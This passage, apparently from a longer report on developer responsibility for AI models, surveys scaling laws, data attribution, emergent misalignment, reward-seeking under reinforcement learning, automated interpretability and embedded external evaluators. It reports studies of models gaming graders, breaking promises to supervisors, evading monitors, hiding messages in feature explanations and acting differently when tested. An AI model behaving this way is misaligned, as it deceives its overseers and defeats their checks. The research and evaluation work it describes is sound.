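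### What scaling laws predict

Developers can predict one result of training very well, which is the loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that for networks of similar design, the final loss follows a simple curve that depends on only three quantities: computing power, the amount of data and the size of the network. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. For computing power, a simple version is

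loss = a × C⁻ᵇ

where *C* is the computing power, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that *b* was about 0.05 for language models. Since 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ is about 0.89, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. OpenAI later used a curve of this kind to predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

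It had less success with some abilities. One test asks whether a bet was sensible given what the person knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this test, but GPT-4 did very well.

Abilities can change suddenly even when the loss changes smoothly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step is 80%, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95%, 36% of the time. Someone who knew the accuracy and the number of steps could predict this, but for most tasks people care about, nobody has a list of the steps.

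The loss is also an average over a huge amount of text. If a model gets much better at predicting one token in a million, so that its loss on that token falls by 5, its average loss falls by only 0.000005. That token might belong to instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer could predict her next model's loss to three decimal places and be unable to tell from that whether the model will learn the instructions.

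Nobody fully understands why the curves have the shape they do. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict constants like *b* in realistic settings from the data and the network's design. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) similarly notes that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. Developers who rely on one are therefore a little like the Babylonian astronomers, who used a cycle to predict eclipses without knowing what caused them.

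### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

A developer would learn more from knowing which pieces of training text produced a given behaviour. Researchers call this training-data attribution, and a single training step can illustrate it.

The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. A setting called the learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters against the gradient. Suppose a network has two parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, and that the gradient is (2, 1) on a training example and (1, −1) on a test question. One step on the training example changes the parameters by

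−0.1 × (2, 1) = (−0.2, −0.1)

and therefore changes the loss on the test question by about

(1 × −0.2) + (−1 × −0.1) = −0.1

So the training example helped the network with the test question. An example with a gradient of (−1, 2) would have raised the test loss by about 0.3. In general, the change in test loss is roughly minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients.

A developer can do this before deployment. She can write a question about nerve agents and a harmful answer to it, look for the training examples that most reduced the model's loss on that answer, and leave them out of the next training run.

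For a frontier model, the calculation takes a great deal of computing and storage. One gradient for a model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, so storing one for each of a billion training passages would take 20 billion gigabytes. The gradients also change during training, so a passage that matters a lot early on may have hardly any effect later. Barez and colleagues survey several methods that need less computing and storage. TracIn adds up dot products like the one above at a limited number of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages that match a model's output word for word, without using gradients.

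Even if the calculation took less compute, scoring each web page by the effect of deleting it would miss causes that are duplicated in the training data. If 1,000 pages repeat the same false claim about a drug, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so the method would score them all as unimportant. Backup attention heads create a similar problem by making a deleted head look unimportant.

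### Watching a network develop

In 2026 Stella Biderman and colleagues argued for studying models throughout training. Barez and colleagues list this approach as one of six orientations in the field and say it aims to understand the causes of models' behaviours. Examining the finished network may show that it associates nurses with women, but only the history of its training can show where the association came from.

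A team led by Biderman had already made such research easier in 2023 by releasing Pythia, a set of 16 language models trained on the same public data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints of each. When the researchers repeated the last part of training from a late checkpoint, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, the models' measured gender bias fell. Because they changed the data themselves, the result is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between the data and the behaviour would be. Companies rarely publish checkpoints of frontier models, but they can keep and study their own.

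Developmental interpretability looks for the points in training when a network changes how it does a task. According to Simon and colleagues, it treats training as a series of phase transitions, somewhat like water freezing, and draws on a mathematical theory by Sumio Watanabe. Its main tool is the local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex the network's current solution is by measuring how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the loss low.

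Suppose a network has two parameters, *w₁* and *w₂*, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below some small number ε form a disc with an area of πε. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, so does the disc. Now suppose the loss is only w₁², so that *w₂* doesn't matter. The good settings form a strip with a width of 2√ε, which becomes only 10 times smaller. In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly in proportion to

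ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, so the simpler solution, which needs only one parameter to be right, has the lower coefficient.

For example, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Then it learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Only in the last phase did it go straight to the cheese. The agent's regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best possible score, decreased in steps while the estimated coefficient increased in steps.

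In the middle phase, a tester who put the cheese only near the top-left corner would have thought the agent was looking for cheese. A developer could learn from the coefficient that the agent's method had changed since her last test, but not what the new method was. The researchers identified the new method by mapping the agent's movements. The agent's regret changed along with the coefficient, so this example doesn't show that the coefficient can reveal a change that ordinary scores miss.

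### Bad code and unrelated bad advice

A small set of training examples can change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code without warning the user. They asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including praise for Nazi leaders and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

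The misalignment almost disappeared when the users in the examples said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class, so the effect depended on more than the code. Before publishing, the team asked for surprise ratings of various possible results from other researchers, who rated the actual results highly surprising.

This is a serious problem for premise 3. Betley's team knew the data, the objective and the method, and had chosen all 6,000 examples, but neither they nor their colleagues expected the result. A developer who did the same in 2024 would have known her training process very well but not foreseen what her model would do.

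Anthropic has since proposed a good explanation, the *persona selection model*, in which a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and the assistant that people talk to is one of them. On this view, fine-tuning can change which character the assistant is. This accounts for both of Betley's results, because someone who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too, while someone who provides it for a class on security is probably a teacher. In 2025 OpenAI researchers also found a feature associated with villainous characters that became more active in the misaligned models and could be used to increase or reduce the misalignment.

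If the explanation is right, good behaviour should spread too. In a later study, OpenAI mixed a small amount of data showing beneficial traits into a realistic training run. The model became more truthful, transparent and open to correction, and did better on dozens of tests in other areas, such as deception and health advice. Some of this improvement appeared even when the beneficial data covered only one domain, and the resulting models were harder to steer towards harm.

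These results support premise 2. Developers now have good reason to expect that training a model to do one bad thing in secret may make it behave worse in general, so a company that did this today could not claim to be surprised. But the persona explanation predicts the direction of the change much better than its size. It doesn't explain why the rate was 20% and not 2%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Part of the evidence for the persona explanation also came from a sparse autoencoder, so people are learning about training partly by looking inside networks. The proposal may therefore be less independent of mechanistic interpretability than it seems.

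### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily in the later stages of training, gives them even less direct control over what a model learns. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is usually another program, such as one that tests whether code works. A model could learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior would be identical in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

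Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish them. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other read the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

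| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers put claims about what the grader wanted in documents rather than in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve the claims in a prompt or recognise the prompt as a test.

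The trend also appeared across 14 sets of coding tasks, although its strength varied. The models increasingly sided with the grader on matters such as which kind of quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and did not mention the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. Models that had learned to cheat on tests were especially likely to side with the grader. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

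*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical toy model, gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind earns rewards on 1% of attempts, but the habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn rewards on all of them. In the toy model, this habit can start out very rare and still take over if the training is diverse enough. This is awkward for developers, because training on more varied tasks is the usual remedy for a model that has learned a narrow trick.

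The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter. Still, a developer can't tell whether her own model has become a reward-seeker just from knowing that it went through a lot of reinforcement learning. She has to measure it, which she can do before release and without any knowledge of circuits.

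The economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, show more generally why knowing the training process may not be enough. In their model, a trainer tells an agent what to do in some situations, hoping to change its preferences so that it also behaves well in others, as employers do with new staff and parents do with children. If the trainer knows what kinds of bias the agent could have, it helps to choose situations whose lessons will carry over, and to over-correct in those situations. If the agent could have any bias at all, the lessons may not carry over, and the trainer does best to correct the agent's behavior in the most important situations one by one. So a developer who wants to predict how a model will behave outside its training situations needs to know something about what networks are disposed to learn, as well as how the model was trained.

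### Traits that nobody rewarded

Charles Darwin observed that people who breed animals for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal unintentionally. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning has the same effect and that the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes it. For a trait that people can recognise in a model's answers, the equation is

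change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω (omega) is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose a model has ten equally likely answers to a question:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
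| Agrees with the user | 4 | 1 |
| Disagrees with the user | 2 | 3 |

The grader rewards only correct answers. After one step, each correct answer is 1.2 times as likely as before and each wrong one 0.7 times as likely. Four of the five answers that agree with the user are correct. The chance that the model agrees with the user therefore rises from 50% to (4 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.7)/10, or 55%, even though the grader didn't reward agreement itself. If three of the five answers in each row had been correct, the chance would have stayed at 50%.

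Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the hints in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched this change in the model's behavior as it happened.

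A close match is not very impressive, because the equation is true by definition and the researchers calculated ω from the model after each update. The equation explains a change after the fact and doesn't predict it. However, a developer can check before training whether the trait and the reward are correlated. In this case she could have predicted the direction of the change without the equation. Most of her questions had four options, so following a hint that is right half the time is better than guessing, which would be right about a quarter of the time.

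Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as a mechanism for emergent misalignment, but this seems incomplete. The equation can describe how the share of harmful answers about dinner guests goes up, but only with the new probabilities as inputs. The puzzle was why examples of bad code should change those probabilities, and the persona explanation accounts for more of that.

In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a related framework, *trait selection decomposition*, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the different pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They say that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion of which traits training favours. Measuring each pressure lets people test claims such as whether training encourages deception. A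 developer who knew which pressure encouraged deception could also remove it, instead of training the model to hide the deception.

The effects of reinforcement learning also depend on the model's condition before it starts. In Soubki and colleagues' simulations, a trait could not spread if no answer showed it at the start. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which early advantages grow. Developers can therefore also act before reinforcement learning, by looking for unwanted traits while these are still rare.

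### A science of averages

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a general scientific theory of deep learning is coming. They call it *learning mechanics* because they expect it to describe how a network's parameters change during training, much as physics describes how objects move through space. Their evidence includes scaling laws, simple networks whose training people can work out exactly with mathematics, and a theory that lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse that rate on a much larger one. They note that nothing about training is hidden, but a great many things interact.

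One objection is that training depends on chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, using two versions of a follow-up question that let the model choose its own reward. The runs produced quite different personalities. One was a Party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and another learned to say that its own answer deserved full marks. Even a developer who understood this process perfectly would not have known which personality a given run would produce.

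But this was a toy project, and a model that sets its own rewards with no criteria will tend to magnify any quirk it develops. Training can be very consistent when the task leaves less freedom. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with quite different designs that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. Chance probably matters most for what the training objective leaves open, which may include a model's character. A company that trains a frontier model once can't see how other runs would have turned out, but it can test the model it has. So this objection counts against relying only on knowledge of the training process.

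The theory's focus on averages is a harder problem. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory mostly describes coarse statistics, and that it favours accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst. Averages are often enough in physics. An engineer can keep a boiler from exploding without tracking individual molecules, because explosions depend on pressure, which is an average. But a model whose answers are excellent on average can still give one patient in a million a fatal answer.

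The theory may also be too low-level. Simon and colleagues expect that it will need help from mechanistic interpretability to answer questions about meaning, and they compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. For example, nobody has an equation with a term for honesty. The work on traits comes closer, but it describes only the traits that someone has decided to measure.

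### What a developer could answer for

Knowledge of how a model was trained does well on two of the tests for the understanding that responsibility requires. People can grasp it, since a description of the data, the graders and their known side effects fits in a report of ordinary length, and it is available before deployment. Its coverage is mixed. Training shapes everything a model does, so in one sense it explains all of the model's behavior, but side effects that nobody has thought to measure are as hidden as circuits that nobody has examined.

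Knowing how a model was trained can help a company foresee the kinds of mistakes it will make, but helps much less in explaining a particular mistake. Suppose a company rewards its model for answers that people like, and people like confident answers. The company can foresee that the model will sometimes be confident and wrong, including about medicines. If a patient then takes a fatal dose on the model's advice, it is fair to ask the company why it used that reward and what it did about the risk. The company will be much less able to explain why the model gave this patient that dose after answering a thousand similar questions correctly.

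Knowing how training affects models also sets a standard of care for developers. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to evade the monitor, as with probes. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) describes a method that confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which are deleted after training. The method does not require anyone to know how the cheating works. In small models with simple monitors, it prevented cheating, including some that the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the task. A developer who has read such research and still trains against her only monitor is taking a risk that she understands, and she can be blamed for it whether or not anyone ever interprets her network.

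This makes her responsible for more than general recklessness. She can take responsibility for the confident errors, the flattery and the eagerness to please a grader because she knew her choices encouraged them, but not in the same way for a concealed goal that nothing in the process gave her reason to expect. Knowing that such goals are possible would give her a reason to look for one, and she might be able to use the training records to choose which checkpoint to examine first.

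## Who holds the understanding: one person, a team or another AI

A developer can learn about a frontier model from training records, probe results and attribution graphs, but no single person produces more than a fraction of them. The tracing condition requires at least one human to understand the system. That person might be an expert who knows the model well herself, a manager who relies on a team, or someone who relies on another AI to explain it.

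### What one expert can know

Psychologists have estimated that a chess master learns to recognise about 50,000 patterns over ten years or more of study. An expert who learned features at that rate would learn only a tiny share of a large dictionary, and by then the company would have replaced the model many times.

The person who approves a release probably doesn't need to know each part of the network individually. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that life scientists study mechanisms at many levels, from molecules to whole ecosystems, and that no single level is the correct one. They argue that the best way to divide up a network depends on the goal, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. The person approving a release mainly wants to know what the model might do. She could remember which dangers her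 staff tested for, how often their methods caught planted examples, what the graders rewarded in training and which parts of the network nobody has examined, since this is far less than a medical student learns.

She can also look things up, because the tracing condition requires only that she be in a position to understand. A doctor with a reference book on her desk is in a position to know whether two drugs interact, even if she can't remember. But the answer must already exist, and she must be able to find it in time to act on it. If anything that research might reveal one day also counted, everyone would already be in a position to understand every model, and the condition would exclude nobody.

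She also needs a reason to ask. Doctors forget to check for drug interactions, so pharmacy software warns them automatically. A developer could build similar warnings into a model's monitoring, such as one that triggers when a feature connected with deception becomes active during a routine task. That warning would be unreliable if the feature's label were inaccurate.

### When each member of a team knows a part

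In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors that reported how long a type of particle lasts. None of the authors could have done the experiment alone, and Hardwig thought that some would not know how the group had arrived at its number. He reasoned that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, because she has good reason to trust the people who do, or only the group knows it.

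If a group understands an AI system but none of its members does, no human meets the tracing condition. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can itself be an agent and can fittingly be held responsible. On their view a court could fine the company, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a human whose understanding could prevent an accident.

List and Pettit also show that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Take a company that will release a model only if it has no hidden goal and its refusals are hard to bypass. Three reviewers disagree:

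| Reviewer | Is it free of hidden goals? | Are its refusals hard to bypass? | Is it safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company puts the first two questions to a vote and combines the results, it will release a model that two of its three reviewers consider unsafe. After an accident, Ben can say he warned about the refusals, and Chloe can say she warned about a hidden goal. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

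At least Ben and Chloe saw a danger. In a worse case, an engineer knows that the model sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams, but believes no customer uses it for prescriptions. A colleague in sales knows that a pharmacy chain has just signed up, but assumes the model handles units correctly. Neither predicts an overdose, although together they know enough to do so.

Somebody could have put the two facts together without knowing how the model represents units. A release manager could ask each engineer what the model gets wrong, ask the sales staff who its users will be, and look for bad combinations of errors and users. She would rely on others for nearly everything she knew, but the pilot in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own example also depends on engineers and mechanics. This is Hardwig's first description, and it seems the better one for a team in which someone has the job of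 putting the parts together.

The release manager's reliance on interpretability researchers still has to be justified. In 2001 Alvin Goldman listed the evidence a novice can use to judge an expert: how well the expert argues, whether other experts agree, what credentials the expert has, whether the expert has an interest in the answer, and how often the expert has been right before. The release manager is worse off by these standards than a city that relies on a structural engineer. Nobody licenses interpretability researchers, and the ones she relies on may own shares in the company. They may have a good track record on disguised requests for weapons, but they can have hardly any track record on concealed goals.

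### Explanations written and checked by AI

Even a large team could not read millions of features, so researchers increasingly use automated interpretability, in which AI models find, describe and test explanations of another model's internals. Barez and colleagues describe the classic procedure:

1. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the model's activations.
2. A language model reads passages on which one feature is strongly active and writes a description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files".
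3. Another language model sees only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each word of some new text.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A low score sends the feature back for another attempt.

The score depends a great deal on the new text. Imagine a feature that is active on the name of a medicine only when a dose follows it, and that the explainer labels simply "names of medicines":

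| Words in the test | Real activation | Activation predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 medicines followed by a dose | 10 | 10 |
| 2 medicines with no dose | 0 | 10 |
| 6 other words | 0 | 0 |

The correlation over these ten words is about 0.61. Without the two medicines that have no dose, it would be 1, but the label would be just as wrong.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of scoring in 2023, when they had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Explanations by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4 was not the only problem. Many neurons are polysemantic, and no short description fits them. Features from sparse autoencoders tend to score better.

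But a high score is weak evidence. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates. The neurons also had little or no causal influence on how the model handled the concepts in the explanations. Today's explainers are far more capable than GPT-4, but they can still fail if they are given the wrong evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 did barely better than chance at picking the feature that mattered from the usual descriptions.

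An AI explainer can also repeat one mistake across every feature it analyses, while human investigators work somewhat independently of one another. A second AI may share that mistake, which makes it less useful as a check than it seems. If 50,000 labels out of a million are wrong and an independent checker catches 90% of them, 5,000 wrong labels will remain. If the checker shares the misunderstanding behind half of the errors, it will miss all 25,000 of those and a tenth of the others, leaving 27,500. Goldman made the same point about people when he argued that a second expert adds nothing to the first expert's testimony if the second would agree with whatever the first said.

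Barez and colleagues also worry that people will trust automated reports too much. A language model can produce an analysis that looks rigorous but omits failed tests, or tailor its explanation to what it infers the researcher wants to hear. If developers then use the analysis to improve the models that produce the explanations, the scores may rise without the explanations improving.

An AI explainer may even mislead on purpose. In 2025 Simon Lermen and colleagues had language models hide information in innocent-looking explanations of features. The explanations fooled an overseeing model and scored about as well as ordinary labels. Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability as having low robustness to deception, but they suggest using AI agents to catch deceptive explanations.

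One proposed safeguard is for human experts to review a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%, that covers both easy and hard cases. The experts would not know whether an explanation came from this sample, had been flagged by an automated check, or had already passed other tests. This matters because reviewers will probably read an explanation less carefully if they know it has passed.

A 5% sample of a million labels is 50,000 labels. If each label takes five minutes, 20 people could review the sample in about five weeks and estimate the overall error rate very precisely. The sample is much less useful for finding something rare. If ten wrong labels conceal a dangerous mechanism, the sample has only a 40% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the reviewer would still have to notice that the label was wrong.

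Other safeguards are better suited to rare dangers. Auditors can plant features designed to fool the explainer and check whether they do. They can have different models explain the same feature and investigate when the explanations conflict, and they can change some activations to see whether the explanation predicts the result. Barez and colleagues also want every automated finding to come with an estimated error rate, measured on features that people already understand. Regulators would treat an unchecked explanation as a hypothesis and would review old findings whenever the developer fine-tuned the model.

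### Understanding an explanation or trusting a report

Suppose an explainer passes these checks and tells the release manager that her model confuses micrograms with milligrams because it represents the two abbreviations almost identically. The philosopher Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why something is true can explain the reason in her own words and work out what would happen in similar cases. If the manager understands the explanation, she will expect the mistake to become rarer when pharmacists write the units out in full, and she can test this. If she only trusts the explainer, she knows that the model makes the mistake but has to ask the explainer about every new case.

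Trust may be enough for the tracing condition, which is mostly about what a system can do and what effects it may have. People often learn such things from reports. Most mathematicians even came to accept a theorem this way, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking nearly 2,000 cases. Many complained, though, that the proof did not show them why the theorem was true.

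However, mathematicians could inspect Appel and Haken's program, whereas an AI explainer is usually another large network that nobody fully understands. If the manager had to understand the explainer before relying on it, she would need a second explainer for the first, and so on. She could instead rely on it because its error rate has been measured, as people do with a thermometer. This works for ordinary labels, but it is less convincing when the explainer might detect that it is being tested and give misleading explanations the rest of the time.

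A person who accepts a machine's explanation can be responsible for the dangers it describes, provided she has evidence of how often such explanations are wrong. She understands the model in Hills's sense only if she can also use the explanation to predict something the machine hasn't told her. Understanding the model is safer than just accepting the explanation, because a wrong prediction would show her that something was wrong.

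### Getting the understanding out of the company

If a manager understands her company's model, she meets the first part of the tracing condition even if nobody outside the company knows that she does. But users, regulators and courts need to know what she knew or could have known to decide fairly whether to hold her responsible. A court can order the company to hand over documents, but usually only after the harm has happened. Secrecy may also weaken the other part of the condition, which requires her to see that others may rightly hold her to account, because people who expect never to be found out can forget that they might still deserve blame.

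Testing a finished model gives outsiders only some of what they need. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their developers, gives several reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some recent incidents arose well before the model was finished. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally, often long before release, and many depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

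On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It said it could not publish all the relevant information, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can require some redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Under earlier terms, it could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

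A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The arrangements differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What limits its public reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
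| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm anything that rests only on talks with employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only internally |
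| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | It writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint but welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that it expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

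Two of the limits matter especially for responsibility. First, if Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks arise inside companies, Transluce will tell the public least about the models that may matter most. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a few people with authority over the company will see them. The second limit concerns Goodfire, the evaluator whose main work is interpretability. Its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well improve OpenAI's understanding of its models, but it will do less to help a court or a regulator understand them.

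The evaluators did secure the right to describe what they could not see or say. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limitations of Apollo's work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo Research can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee told Apollo's team. These disclosures at least show readers where evidence is missing.

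A public report can leave out much of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

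They are in much the same position as the release manager with her specialists, and they can ask similar questions about METR's interests and record. Access alone isn't enough to answer them all. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She also thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" companies that don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check.

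Parliament has now faced this problem. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full version of METR's report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish information doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If he gets one, the committee will see what METR relied on, but most of its members will probably still need METR to explain it.
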